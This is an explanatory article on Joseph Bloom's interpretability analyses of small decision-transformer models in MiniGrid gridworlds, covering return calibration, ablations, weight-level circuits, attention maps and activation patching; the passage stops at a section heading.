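The model avoids walls throughout, even though hitting one would be an easy way to get −1. This could match the data if the recorded agent rarely hit walls. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor commanded to get −1 should hit walls more often than the recorded agent did. Suppose a fifth of the episodes that passed through some position ended at −1, and moving forward there always leads to −1. The command then makes that move five times as likely. But if the recorded agent hit the wall only once in a thousand visits, the perfect predictor would still hit it only once in 200. Bloom's reading of the weights suggests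 another cause, the way he encoded walls as numbers.

Bloom also reports that, on the way to the goal, the model stops walking into obstacles once the commanded return is above about 0.2 to 0.3. This seems to conflict with the table, where the model already avoids obstacles at a commanded return of 0. Both can be true if the switching point differs between positions. In the one-layer derivation, for example, attention to the return token crosses one half at a return of $-d/c$, which depends on the state. The table may describe typical play over whole episodes, while the threshold may describe particular positions near the goal. Bloom gives no breakdown by position, so the range of 0.2 to 0.3 is rough and may not apply across the whole grid.

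*Calibration Enhanced Decision Maker* (2026) proposes a measure of calibration called Expected Agent Calibration Error and applies its method for improving calibration to decision transformers, among other models. For Bloom's model, a single score would not show that the errors lie where the training data is thin or absent, which is the most informative feature of the curve.

### The interval between −1 and 0

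No episode can end with a return between −1 and 0, so the gap there in the recorded returns is unavoidable. To average −0.5, the model would have to crash in some episodes and time out or reach the goal in others, and training doesn't teach it to do that. The return token also stays at −0.5 until the episode ends, so the problem lasts for the whole episode.

A small change in the model's decisions can also make part of the curve steep, because an episode contains many decisions. Suppose the agent meets an obstacle 50 times in an episode, has the same chance of crashing each time, and times out if it never crashes.

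| Chance of crashing per encounter | Chance of surviving all 50 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | −0.05 |
| 1% | 61% | −0.39 |
| 5% | 8% | −0.92 |
| 10% | 0.5% | −0.99 |

The difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of crashing would be hard to notice in any single decision, but over a whole episode it accounts for half the range between surviving and always failing. A calibration curve can therefore look like a switch even if the action probabilities change gradually.

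### The dispute over low positive returns

The data contains some low positive returns, but not many. When Bloom commanded 0.3, the model achieved closer to 0.8. Under MiniGrid's standard formula with a limit of 300 steps, a return of 0.3 means reaching the goal on step 233, and 0.8 means reaching it on step 67. Bloom says only that he discounted the reward by time, so his exact numbers may differ. Apparently, the model went for the goal at almost any positive command, and the size of the command had little effect on when it arrived.

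Bloom's first explanation was that the agent has little data to learn from and must arrive after a precise number of steps, which is hard when moving obstacles can delay it. A reader commented that randomness should not prevent calibration on average. It might be hard to arrive on exactly step 14, but an agent could arrive between steps 10 and 18, with the early and late arrivals balancing out.

Bloom replied that this might be right with unlimited training data, but he suspected that the real data was too sparse at low positive returns to give a strong signal. He also thought that the loss from finishing at the wrong time was probably very small compared with the loss from confusing success and failure, so the network might use little of its capacity for timing. He added that his numerical encoding of the grid had made calibration worse in the positive range.

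The reader is right that a calibrated agent is possible. Under the standard formula, each extra step lowers the return by the same amount, so for an agent that always reaches the goal, the average return depends only on the average arrival time. But a decision transformer copies recorded actions, so Paster and colleagues' argument about luck applies. In some slow episodes, balls probably kept blocking a recorded agent that was heading straight for the goal. A model that copies those moves will usually meet fewer balls and arrive sooner. Bloom therefore conceded slightly too much, because unlimited data would not remove this bias. Still, bad luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 160 steps on a small grid.

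An agent can avoid reaching the goal too early by waiting, but it cannot make up for being late. Under the same formula, an agent commanded to get 0.3 can no longer get exactly that return if it has not reached the goal by step 233. The return token stays at 0.3, but every recorded episode with that return had ended by then, so the network has to extrapolate.

Adding many slow successes to the training data and repeating the sweep would test Bloom's explanation directly. If the curve moved toward the diagonal, scarce data would be at least part of the cause. His second model offers some indirect evidence, because nothing in its task moves at random.

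### The Memory task

The second model, MemoryDT, comes from Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023). In MiniGrid's Memory task, the agent starts at the left end of a corridor beside an instruction object, either a key or a ball. The far end has a key on one side and a ball on the other. The agent earns a positive reward, usually discounted by time, if it steps onto the square next to the matching object. The episode ends with a reward of 0 if it goes to the other object or runs out of time. Only the instruction and the arrangement of the two objects at the far end vary, so the task has four versions.

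A follow-up post, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), points out that changing either fact always reverses the correct turn. On the best route, the agent walks forward four times, turns and walks forward again, and it sees the instruction only once. The network therefore needs a window that reaches back to the start, and MemoryDT's covers nine time steps.

Bloom generated the training data with the BabyAI agent, an existing recurrent design, which he trained with PPO until it reliably solved the task. He then recorded 24,000 episodes, a third of them sampled at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature 5 divides every logit by five, which makes action choice much more random. For example, if the best action leads each of the six others by 5 logits, the agent picks it 96% of the time at temperature 1 but only 31% at temperature 5. The temperature-5 episodes took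 the agent off its usual route, and some showed it recovering.

The data also contains actions that do nothing useful in this task, such as dropping an object. PPO training often includes a bonus for varied behaviour, and Bloom explains that the agent had learned to earn this bonus by taking useless actions when they reduced its reward only slightly. The high temperature made such actions even more common.

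Bloom found that MemoryDT was calibrated similarly to the first model. It reproduced both successful and unsuccessful episodes but had not learned how the return depends on the time taken. This bears on the dispute about obstacles because, once a Memory episode has begun, the outcome depends only on the agent's actions, so randomness in the environment can't explain the poor timing. According to the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a perfect predictor in such an environment would achieve any commanded return that recorded play reaches often enough from every starting position. MemoryDT must therefore have had too little data at some returns or learned the data imperfectly. That agrees with Bloom's reply to the reader, but it doesn't show which of the two was responsible, and the obstacle model may have had other problems.

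### Success and failure on command

When the commanded return is 0.90, MemoryDT walks to the end of the corridor, turns toward the object that matches the instruction and walks to it, choosing each action with high confidence. When the commanded return is 0, it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object.

Bloom studied the model in an app that displays its action probabilities while a person moves the agent with the keyboard, so he could put the agent in positions the model would not have chosen. He found that the model makes a real choice at only one square on the route, at the end of the corridor, where the agent faces the wall. Once the agent had turned, the model went forward even if it had given the other turn a higher probability just before, with one exception described below.

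The command influences the agent's choice of turn much more than the step after it. If a person turns the agent toward the wrong object while the command is 0.90, a perfect predictor would nearly always turn back, because going forward leads toward a return of 0 and the recorded agent would rarely have done that in high-return episodes. Such recoveries may have been too rare in the data for the network to learn from.

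At a command of 0, the model also spreads its probability over many more actions, including useless ones such as "done" and "drop", which get none at 0.90. Bloom's summary mentions this wide spread only for positions off the usual route.

The training data probably explains this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent succeeded in 95% of the episodes at temperature 1 and 40% of those at temperature 5. The high-temperature episodes would then make up 96% of the failures but only 46% of the successes, so a model given a command of 0 would mostly imitate the high-temperature agent. Bloom describes the return as leaking information about which agent to simulate, though imperfectly, because the high-temperature agent sometimes succeeds too. The model also seemed to start acting like the high-temperature agent when it was moved off its usual route. If so, MemoryDT combines the return it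 is given with an estimate of the player's quality that it infers from the moves.

A reader of Bloom's first post described a similar pattern in an informal experiment. He had trained a comparable model on a mix of a competent agent's play and random actions in a simple grid game. At a commanded return of 1, the model chose the competent agent's actions, and at 0 it gave all actions equal probability.

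MemoryDT departs from its routine when the instruction is a key, the target key is at the top of the map and the ball is at the bottom. The agent walks from left to right, so the key is on its left. At a commanded return of about 0.9, the model doesn't strongly favour any one action at the end of the corridor. If the agent always takes the model's most probable action, it turns right twice, sees the instruction again, then turns right a third time and goes on to collect the reward. Three right turns leave it facing the same way as one left turn, so this "look back" adds only two steps. At a commanded return of 0, the model turns right, toward the ball, 88% of the time.

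Bloom takes the 88% as a sign that the model does "know" which turn loses, and calls its hesitation at 0.9 an apparent contradiction. But a right turn is also the first move of the look back, so the first action alone is weak evidence. The next action is more informative, because an agent heading for the ball goes forward while an agent looking back turns right again. The two results may also be consistent. If the recorded agent tended to look back in this version of the task, a good predictor would do the same at 0.9 and still turn toward the ball at 0. Comparing MemoryDT's action preferences with those of the original agent, which Bloom listed as future work, would help settle this.

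### From behaviour to mechanism

In a sweep, the experimenter changes only the command, so with enough episodes any difference in average behaviour must come from the command. A model that receives no command cannot show such a difference. *Decision Transformer Pocket*, the model card of a very small corridor model, reports that the model took a small nearby reward in all 300 episodes with a command of 0.4, and a larger distant one in all 300 with a command of 1.0. A behaviour clone without a return input took the requested reward in 33.3% and 66.7% of cases. These figures add up to 100%, as expected if the clone acts the same way whatever the target.

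Sweeps reveal much less about how the network produces the difference. The same calibration curve could come from an attention head whose attention shifts with the return, or from a head whose attention stays fixed while its output grows steadily, with the MLP layer turning that growth into a sudden change of action.

Varying the return while the agent stays in one position narrows the possible explanations, because it measures single decisions and removes the effect of repetition. In the one-layer derivation, the difference between two actions' logits changes linearly with the return if attention is fixed, so a curve would show that attention depends on the return. Bloom's first model has no layer normalisation, but its MLP layer can make the relationship curved even when attention is fixed.

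Bloom saw sweeping the return mainly as a way to find where to look, and compared it to flashing lights on and off from a distance. To identify the components behind a switch in behaviour, he had to remove them one at a time. In the first model, this linked obstacle avoidance to one attention head and part of goal avoidance to the other.

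## A one-layer gridworld model: weights and ablations

Joseph Bloom's one-layer model for the Dynamic Obstacles task has two attention heads, an MLP and a residual stream of width 128. Its context window is one step long, so it chooses each action from only two tokens, the commanded return and the current view of the grid. Bloom also trained versions with zero or two layers, with residual streams of width 32 and 64, and with four heads.

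He simplified the original design to keep the network as linear as possible. He removed all layer normalisation and the tanh functions that Chen and colleagues applied to some embeddings. The only nonlinear steps left are the softmax in each attention head and the activation function in the MLP.

### How the return reaches the action

The action comes from the state token, and only an attention head can bring the return there. Write $x_s$ for the state token, $h_0$ and $h_1$ for what the two heads add to it, and $m$ for the function that the MLP computes. The final vector is then

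$$z = y + m(y), \qquad y = x_s + h_0 + h_1 .$$

The state token $x_s$ contains only the view and the time, so the return can affect the action only through the heads $h_0$ and $h_1$. The MLP can use only the information about the return that the heads have already brought over. If both heads gave a constant output, the model would act the same way at every command. The versions with no layers have no heads, so they could not have responded to the command.

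Fixed attention weights without an MLP would not be enough either, because a higher command would then shift forward's lead over right by the same amount in every situation. The trained model shifts that lead in opposite directions for a ball and for the goal, so either its attention weights must depend on the view or its MLP must combine the view with the return.

This also answers a commenter's question about whether the model at −1 was roughly the model at 1 plus a constant bias toward turning left. Bloom replied that the two behave in characteristically different ways. A constant bias could not make the model more likely to go to balls and less likely to go to the goal.

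Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without an MLP amounts to a set of simple rules. Some predict the next token from the current one, and others, called skip-trigrams, also use one earlier token. Bloom describes his model as learning similar three-part rules, each combining a return, a feature of the view and an action. An example would be "high return, ball ahead, don't go forward".

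### Measuring each component's contribution

The preference direction $p$ for forward over right is the final matrix's row for forward minus its row for right. Its dot product with $z$ splits into four terms:

$$p \cdot z = p \cdot x_s + p \cdot h_0 + p \cdot h_1 + p \cdot m(y)$$

The total is the logit for forward minus the logit for right, apart from a possible constant, and each term is one component's contribution. A total of 0 means the two actions are equally probable, and a total of 2.2 means forward is nine times as probable as right.

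This measure excludes the third action, turning left. Bloom found that the logits for left and right are strongly correlated, so comparing forward with right gives a fair idea of whether the agent will move forward or turn.

A component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because the MLP takes the heads' output as input. Removing head 0 takes away $p \cdot h_0$ but also changes the MLP's contribution by $p \cdot m(y) - p \cdot m(y - h_0)$. A head that directly adds little to the preference direction could still have a large effect through the MLP. Bloom therefore used the contributions to get an idea of what each component did, then ablated the components one at a time.

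### The ablations

Bloom replaced each component's output with its mean and reports similar results when he replaced it with zero. He illustrates the results with one position for each component.

In the test of head 0, the agent stands above the goal and faces it, with a commanded return of −1. Entering the goal would earn a positive reward, and the intact model gives forward a probability of about 0. With head 0 ablated, forward rises to 0.48, against 0.24 for right and 0.28 for left. The ablation removes the head's own push against forward and weakens the MLP's. Forward is then twice as probable as right, a lead of only 0.69 logits, so the ablation removes the strong avoidance without producing a strong preference for moving toward the goal.

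The test of head 1 places the agent in front of an obstacle, a ball, with a commanded return of 0.9. Ablating the head raises the probability of the forward action from about 0 to 0.9, so the agent usually walks into the ball. Again, part of the change comes from the head itself and part from the MLP.

When the command is −1 and the agent faces the goal from the left, ablating the MLP raises forward from about 0 to 0.88. (A caption describes the goal square as an obstacle, but the text makes clear that it is the goal.) Head 0 doesn't seem to suppress forward from this side.

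The MLP result does not explain how the return reaches the MLP, which can receive it only through a head. If the model does enter the goal from the left at high commands, a head must pass the MLP information about whether the command is high. Head 1 might do this, or both heads might, in which case the MLP would still receive the information if either one were ablated. Bloom does not say which, and ablating both heads in this position would help settle it.

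Together with the contributions, the ablations give this division of labour:

| Component | Behaviour that Bloom linked to it | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| State token | Avoiding walls, moving into the goal | All |
| Head 0 | Avoiding the goal from above | −1 and 0 |
| Head 1 | Avoiding obstacles | 0 and above |
| MLP | Avoiding the goal from the left | −1 |
| MLP | Amplifying the output of both heads | Various |

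Heads 0 and 1 mainly hold the agent back. Head 0 does not encourage it to enter the goal at positive commands, and head 1 does not encourage it to hit obstacles at a command of −1. The state token usually pushes the agent strongly toward moving forward unless a wall is ahead, so the agent advances when neither head opposes it. On this reading, a high command gets the agent into the goal mostly by removing the resistance to entering it.

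The agent's view turns with the agent, and the goal is in a corner. An agent that approaches the goal from above has the outer wall on its left, while one that approaches from the left has the wall on its right. The state embedding has separate weights for every square in the view, so these are quite different inputs. This may explain why avoiding the goal depends on the side from which the agent approaches.

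The training data may also have included more approaches from one side. The model tends to circle the grid clockwise, and this tendency involves both heads and the MLP. Bloom thinks it probably comes from the PPO agent, which succeeded by going clockwise and so added many clockwise routes to the data. A clockwise route along the walls reaches this corner from above. If most recorded successes arrived that way, the model trained on many more examples of the approach that head 0 handles.

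### What the state token contributes on its own

The state token can favour an action before any information about the return arrives. Replying to a commenter who found this puzzling, Bloom gave an example in which a wall to the agent's left made the state token strongly favour forward over right. He took this to mean that some behaviours are independent of the return, so the network can encourage them directly from what the agent sees. The time vector also contributes directly to the choice of action. It favours forward slightly more as the episode goes on, but Bloom was unsure whether this means anything.

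The wall-avoiding part of the state token is simple enough to calculate by hand. Farama's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists MiniGrid's object numbers as 1 for an empty square, 2 for a wall, 6 for a ball and 8 for a goal, and its colour numbers as 1 for green, 2 for blue and 5 for grey. Bloom passed these numbers directly to the linear layer, so an input of 8 has eight times the effect of an input of 1.

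For the square directly in front of the agent, each unit of the object number adds 0.27 to the difference between forward and right (forward minus right), and each unit of the colour number subtracts 0.742. In this task, walls are grey, balls are blue, the goal is green, and empty squares have colour number 0.

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to forward minus right |
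|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 − 0.742 × 0 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

Through this route alone, replacing an empty square with a wall divides the odds of forward over right by about 31. Replacing it with a ball divides them by only 1.14, and replacing it with the goal multiplies them by about 3. The state token therefore makes the model less likely to walk into walls and somewhat more likely to enter the goal, but has almost no effect on whether it walks into balls.

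The model recognises walls largely by their colour. The object weight is positive, so on that channel alone a wall would score slightly higher than an empty square. A testable prediction is that a red ball would contribute 0.27 × 6 = 1.62, more than the goal does, because red has colour number 0. A grey ball would contribute −2.09, which is most of a wall's negative contribution. Head 1 might still stop the agent from hitting a red ball, but the state token would make a collision more likely. Bloom suggested training on tasks with varied obstacle and goal colours, which would make this shortcut useless.

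The calculation covers one of the 49 squares in view. Many others have weights large enough to affect the decision, and Bloom found their overall pattern noisy. He suspected that this was partly due to the task. Walls always stand next to other walls, and the goal never changes colour or corner, so the network can recognise the same situation from many different squares. If it spreads the weight across all of them, no single weight will look important.

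### The obstacle-avoidance circuit

Bloom traced one behaviour, avoiding obstacles at positive commands, through the weights of head 1, starting with the return token. Each unit of return moves this token by about 1.13 in the forward-minus-right direction and about −0.16 in the right-minus-left direction. If a head copied the return token unchanged to the state token, a higher return would make the agent more likely to go forward and have little effect on which way it turned.

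The value 1.13 describes the embedding before head 1's OV matrix acts on it. For each unit of return, the head adds its attention weight times $p \cdot W_O W_V u$, where $u$ is the return's learned vector. The matrix $W_O W_V$ could preserve, shrink or reverse the forward push. Training also did not directly encourage a forward push in the raw return token, because the network never predicts an action from that position. The figure is suggestive, but the behaviour depends on the size of the push after the OV matrix, which Bloom does not report.

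In head 1, each unit of the object number in the square ahead lowers the state token's attention score for the return token by 0.244, and each unit of the colour number lowers it by 0.217. Anything other than an empty square ahead therefore shifts attention from the return token to the state token, the only other token the head can attend to. If the return token was making the agent more likely to move forward, this shift weakens that effect.

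Attending to the state token then has an effect of its own. Through head 1's OV circuit, each unit of the object number ahead changes the forward logit by −0.864, and each unit of the colour number changes it by 0.168. Multiplying both sets of weights by MiniGrid's numbers shows what they imply for each kind of square:

| Square ahead | Change in attention score for the return token, per unit of weight | Change in forward logit at full attention to the state token |
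|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

A ball ahead lowers the forward logit by nearly 4 more than an empty square does. A wall has almost the same effect as an empty square, because its high colour number cancels the effect of its object number. This fits the finding that the state token, not head 1, handles walls.

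The MLP tends to strengthen whatever the heads write, which Bloom thinks helps them overcome the state token's forward push. The OV weights above leave this step out because they follow only the route that bypasses the MLP. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* (2023), an introductory post, shows why the route through the MLP is harder to analyse. An MLP after the heads splits the OV circuit into two linear pieces, one from the tokens to the MLP's neurons and one from the neurons to the logits, with a nonlinear function in between, while the QK circuit stays in one piece. Callum McDougall, who helped run the training programme where Bloom began the project, suggested comparing the directions that the neurons read with the directions that the heads write, and Bloom planned to do so.

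### How much the circuit explains

Of the two parts of the explanation, suppressing forward seems to matter more than losing the forward push. At a command of 0.9, the return's learned vector carries a forward push of about 0.9 × 1.13 = 1.02, so the head could remove at most that much, even if the OV matrix preserved the push perfectly. Suppression by a ball can reach 4.85. The comparison is rough because the first number measures forward minus right and the second measures forward alone.

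The behaviour at a commanded return of 0 supports the same conclusion. The return then multiplies its learned vector by zero, so this vector adds no forward push that could be lost. Head 1 still prevents collisions, probably through what it writes when it attends to the state token.

At a commanded return of −1, head 1 has to stop suppressing forward, and the formula for the attention score suggests how it might. In the one-layer derivation, the return token's score was $cR$ plus a term that does not depend on the commanded return $R$, with $c$ depending on the view. If Bloom computed his attention weights from the return's learned vector, as is usual for a QK circuit, they describe changes in $c$, which are multiplied by $R$. A ball lowers $c$ by 1.65 compared with an empty square. This reduces attention to the return token when $R$ is positive, has no effect when $R$ is 0 and increases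 attention to the return token when $R$ is negative. At −1, a ball would then draw attention away from the state token, weakening the suppression when the agent must crash to get the commanded return. Bloom does not test this mechanism, which would let the same weights produce opposite responses to a ball depending on the sign of $R$.

It is less certain how far attention moves. Suppose head 1 divides its attention equally between the two tokens when the square ahead is empty, at a command of 0.9. A ball lowers the return token's score by 1.49, which would cut that token's share of attention from 50% to 18%. However, attention heads normally divide their scores by the square root of the head's width. For two heads sharing 128 numbers, the usual width is 64, so the divisor is 8. If the published weights don't already include this division, the share falls only to 45%. The shift also depends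 on the state token's score for itself and on the other squares in view.

Measuring head 1's attention with and without a ball ahead would resolve this, as would holding that attention at its empty-square value while a ball is ahead. Bloom's ablation removed the head's whole output, so it shows that the head matters but doesn't separate the effect of where it attends from the effect of what it writes.

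The model's behaviour at the goal is a more serious difficulty. According to the weights, head 1 should suppress forward even more strongly for the goal than for a ball, yet at a command of 0.9 the model avoids balls and enters the goal. The state token favours the goal over a ball by 1.28 on the square ahead. At equal attention, head 1 can only reduce that advantage, and reverses it when more than about two thirds of its attention is on the state token. The behaviour requires a far bigger difference, since raising the probability of forward from 1% to 90%, with the other two actions equally likely, takes a change of about 6.8 logits.

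So the weights for the square ahead explain why head 1 stops the agent at a ball, but not why it fails to stop the agent at the goal. Something else in the model must overcome the suppression at the goal. The model could recognise the corner from the surrounding walls, for instance, or the MLP could treat the two cases differently. Bloom notes that the suppression applies to the goal as well as to obstacles, but he does not trace what overcomes it.

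### What the number codes caused

MiniGrid numbers each kind of object, and a single weight on the object channel applies to all of them. An obstacle is 6 and the goal is 8, so an obstacle's input on that channel is three quarters of the goal's. Bloom regretted using this encoding. The usual alternative, one-hot encoding, gives each kind of object its own input, which is 1 when that object is present and 0 otherwise, so the network can learn a separate weight for each kind.

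The encoding makes all object types share one weight in head 1, so the weight of −0.864 that lowers forward by 5.18 for a ball also lowers it by 6.91 for the goal. Bloom blamed the encoding for the early versions that avoided the goal. A commenter thought he had weakly predicted this problem when he read how Bloom encoded the grid. He took it as a reminder that reward shapes models rather than being given to them as a goal, so details of the input can affect which habits they learn. Bloom agreed and added that a model's built-in biases may make some kinds of agent easier for it to simulate than others.

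Bloom also concluded that the encoding directly explains why the state token discourages walls so much more strongly than balls. This is less convincing, because the encoding allowed the state token to discourage both while still favouring the goal. For example, object and colour weights of 1 and −4 would have given contributions of 1 for an empty square, −18 for a wall, −2 for a ball and 4 for the goal.

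The state token's direct effect on the action cannot depend on the return, which is a simpler reason for it not to respond to balls. The model avoids walls at every commanded return, so a fixed rule works for them. Whether it should avoid a ball depends on the commanded return, and only the attention heads can supply that information. A network with one-hot inputs might well divide the work the same way.

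Bloom's later work offers some support for this. In reply to another question, he said he had replicated the results with a "less nasty encoding" and found them mostly similar and a little easier to interpret. He does not list which findings carried over, so we can't tell from his reply whether the encoding explains any particular weight. But if the encoding were the main reason for the model's overall organisation, changing it should have made more difference.

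### How far to trust the analysis

Bloom described the work as a proof of concept and practice rather than rigorous evidence. He found the circuit largely by playing the game in an app that displayed the model's activations. This is a good way to notice patterns, but he acknowledged that he might not have noticed counterexamples. He also wrote that none of his methods would have detected strange behaviour in rare situations. The example positions show that ablation can have a large effect, but not how often it does. Running the ablated models for a few hundred episodes at each command and counting collisions and goal entries would have measured this.

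Bloom also chose the training settings to make the model easy to interpret. He kept training long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, so that weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero, would favour general rules over memorised cases. This task has no doors, so the channel that describes them is always zero, and weight decay had shrunk that channel's weights to around $10^{-38}$. An example command in his project documentation trains a network of the same width on this task for 5,000 epochs, though he does not identify it as the run he analysed.

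The extra training may limit how widely the result applies. Bloom saw some evidence that the model played well long before it became interpretable, so the same network trained only until its performance levelled off might play equally well without such a clear division between its heads.

The commenter who had anticipated the encoding problem already believed that training produces behaviours that particular situations switch on, but he had not expected the ablations to separate them so clearly. Bloom replied that he had not expected it either, although reasons were easy to think of afterwards. Bloom suggested measuring the separation with excluded loss, which is how much worse a model predicts when one mechanism is missing.

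One such reason is the size of the network. The return can influence the action only through two heads and the MLP that takes their output, so any behaviour that depends on the return must involve at least one of these three components. Some separation between behaviours is therefore likely even if networks have no strong tendency to keep them apart. The separation is also incomplete. Avoiding the goal involves different components depending on the side of approach, clockwise movement involves all three, and the MLP is involved in nearly every behaviour.

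Bloom's documentation lists a stricter test, causal scrubbing, as future work. This method takes every activation that should be irrelevant under a proposed explanation, replaces it with one from another input, and checks whether the behaviour persists. For head 1, it would show whether the square ahead is enough to explain obstacle avoidance, or whether the head also depends on the walls and corners around it.

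Bloom saw no strong reason to expect equally clean localisation in larger models. His model had no layer normalisation and used just two tokens and three actions, so he could add up contributions in a way that most transformers do not allow. He considered his success only weak evidence that the same methods would work on more complicated decision transformers. He told the commenter that he would be more interested in explaining the localisation if it reappeared in a bigger model with a harder task and, above all, a longer window.

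## A three-layer gridworld model: attention maps and activation patching

After studying a one-layer model, Joseph Bloom wanted to study one with a longer window and a harder task, and MemoryDT has both. The model has to retain an object's identity for several time steps, then turn toward the matching object or the other one, depending on the commanded return. Bloom presented it in May 2023 in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* and wrote that he did not yet understand any of its circuits well. His evidence about how the model uses the return internally consists of a few attention maps and one patching experiment whose result he could not explain.

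### The network and its repeated return

The network has over a million parameters. It has three layers, each with eight attention heads, and a residual stream of width 256, so each head has 32 dimensions. Unlike the one-layer model, it uses layer normalisation, and its MLPs use GeLU, a smooth activation function. Bloom had kept the first model as linear as possible and wished he could avoid both.

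The window holds 26 tokens, or nine time steps of three tokens each, minus the final action, which the network must predict. Each observation is a 7 by 7 by 20 one-hot array, so different objects no longer share a weight as they did in the first model.

The model again embeds the return by multiplying it by a learned vector. (Bloom gives this vector 128 entries, which cannot be right for a stream of width 256. His first model had a width of 128, so the figure probably comes from there.) The task's only reward comes on the last step, so every return token in the window holds the same number.

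The program also copies the commanded return into time steps before the episode began. When the agent reaches the end of the corridor, it has taken four steps and made five observations, and four blank time steps fill the rest of the window. Bloom numbers the observations S1 to S9, so the agent's first real observation is S5 and it chooses its turn at S9. On the usual route, the instruction is visible only in S5, while the commanded return appears in all nine return tokens, R1 to R9.

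Bloom found this redundancy awkward and gave it as one reason for considering other kinds of model. If a head averages the nine return tokens, changing one from 0.9 to 0 lowers the average only to 0.8, so the test could miss a strong dependence on the return. The change also gives the network an input that never occurs in training, where all nine are the same. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that in theory only the latest return affects the action prediction, but a trained network may still use the earlier copies.

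### Attention at two commanded returns

Bloom shows the attention of one first-layer head at a commanded return of 0.90. The state and action tokens attend to S5, the observation that shows the instruction, but not to the return tokens. (His wording could also mean that the return tokens do not attend to S5.) Action tokens also attend to earlier actions. Bloom suspected this could lead to a form of memorisation or help the network infer which agent it was simulating. The second idea is plausible because the high-temperature agent took many useless actions, so past actions are good evidence of which agent produced an episode.

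At a commanded return of 0, the state tokens still attend to S5, but all the return and action tokens after R7 now attend to R7. Bloom had some theories about this change but left them for a later post.

A first-layer head reads tokens before they have exchanged any information, and all the return tokens contain the same return, so R7 can differ from R6 and R8 only in the vector that marks its time step. A command of 0 multiplies the return's learned vector by zero, so the time vector probably makes up more of each return token after layer normalisation. That might make it easier for the head to attend to a single time step, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to the seventh.

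The new attention to R7 also doesn't directly affect the turn, because the network predicts the turn at S9 and the state tokens in this head still attend to S5. Information the other tokens collect from R7 can influence the turn only if a head in a later layer moves it to S9. The return might also reach S9 through one of the seven other first-layer heads.

### Why attention does not establish use

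An attention head's output depends on its attention weights and on what its OV circuit does with each token. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on a state token and 10% on a return token. If its OV circuit would add 0.1 to a logit with full attention on the state token, and 5 with full attention on the return token, then the state token contributes 0.09 and the return token contributes 0.5, more than five times as much.

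A large attention weight can also have little effect on the model's output. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to some token even when none is useful. This could be why R7 receives attention when the command is 0, if the head's OV circuit writes almost nothing from it. Later layers can also cancel what a head writes or not use it.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) drew a stronger conclusion from attention in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*. They trained a decision transformer on recorded movements of a simulated four-legged robot and averaged the first-layer attention from the current state token over episodes. Most of this attention went to other state tokens, and little went to return tokens. They inferred that the return would not significantly influence the action.

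The behavioural evidence does suggest a weak influence. The return-to-go fell well below zero by the end of the episode for every target tested, so the robot earned much more than the user had commanded. But the attention map does not establish the cause. It covers only the network's first layer and doesn't show how strongly the heads respond to the return tokens they attend to. Replacing the return tokens' contribution to each head, while keeping the attention weights fixed, would test the explanation more directly.

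Other work on decision transformers also relies on attention maps. Chen and colleagues plotted the attention weights for one successful episode of their key-and-door task, using the model variant that also predicts returns. The weights were concentrated near important events, such as picking up the key, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had associated those events with reward. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) splits each action into several tokens and treats attention to the attack token as evidence of that action's influence. Both interpretations are reasonable guesses, but confirming them would require an intervention.

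### Two patching experiments

Activation patching is such an intervention. Bloom copied activations from a run he called clean into one he called corrupted, and measured the result as

$$\text{restored logit difference} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $D$ is the logit for turning left minus the logit for turning right. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean run's preference completely. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible too.

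Both experiments start from the one version of the task in which MemoryDT tends to look back at the instruction before choosing. In this version, the instruction is a key, the matching key is on the agent's left, and the ball is on its right.

In the first experiment, Bloom changed the instruction from a key to a ball, which moved the logit difference from −0.066 to −8.275. Left and right turns had been about equally probable, but after the change a right turn was about 3,900 times as probable as a left turn. Patching showed information about the instruction moving immediately from S5 to S9, which matches the attention map, where state tokens attend to S5.

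In the second experiment, Bloom changed the commanded return in every return token. The clean logit difference was −0.066 and the corrupted one was −5.096. This time he saw what he called "some kind of 'collection'", ending in the MLP of layer 1 (the second of three, because he numbers layers from zero). That MLP restored 0.87 of the difference, while the MLP of layer 2, the last one, restored none of it.

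A restored value of 0.87 corresponds to a patched logit difference of about −0.72. A right turn is about 163 times as probable as a left turn before the patch and about twice as probable after it. The layer-1 MLP can therefore carry most of the return's effect on this choice.

Bloom called the zero for the last MLP weird and wondered whether he had made a mistake. The two numbers are compatible, though, if he patched each MLP's output separately, because the layer-1 MLP's output stays in the residual stream and can affect the logits directly. For example, suppose that changing the return changes the layer-1 MLP's direct contribution to the logit difference by 4.4, while the layer-2 MLP contributes the same amount in both runs. Patching the first then restores 4.4 of the total difference of 5.03, a fraction of 0.87, and patching the second restores nothing. This example ignores the final layer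 normalisation, which could change the sizes of these contributions.

Another of Bloom's measurements makes the zero somewhat more surprising. He compared the output weights of each MLP neuron with the directions that raise the logits for left, right and forward. In later layers, more neurons aligned with these directions, and the alignment was stronger. The last MLP could therefore change the turn, but the weights show only what its neurons can do when they are active, and they may have been equally active in both runs.

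Calculating each MLP's direct contribution to the logit difference in both runs would help settle this, as would path patching, which Bloom planned to use. Path patching changes the signal along only one route, such as from the layer-1 MLP straight to the logits. The 0.87 does not limit the other components to 0.13, because patching effects can overlap. If a head supplies the MLP with the return, patching that head could restore much of the same effect.

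### The labels for the return

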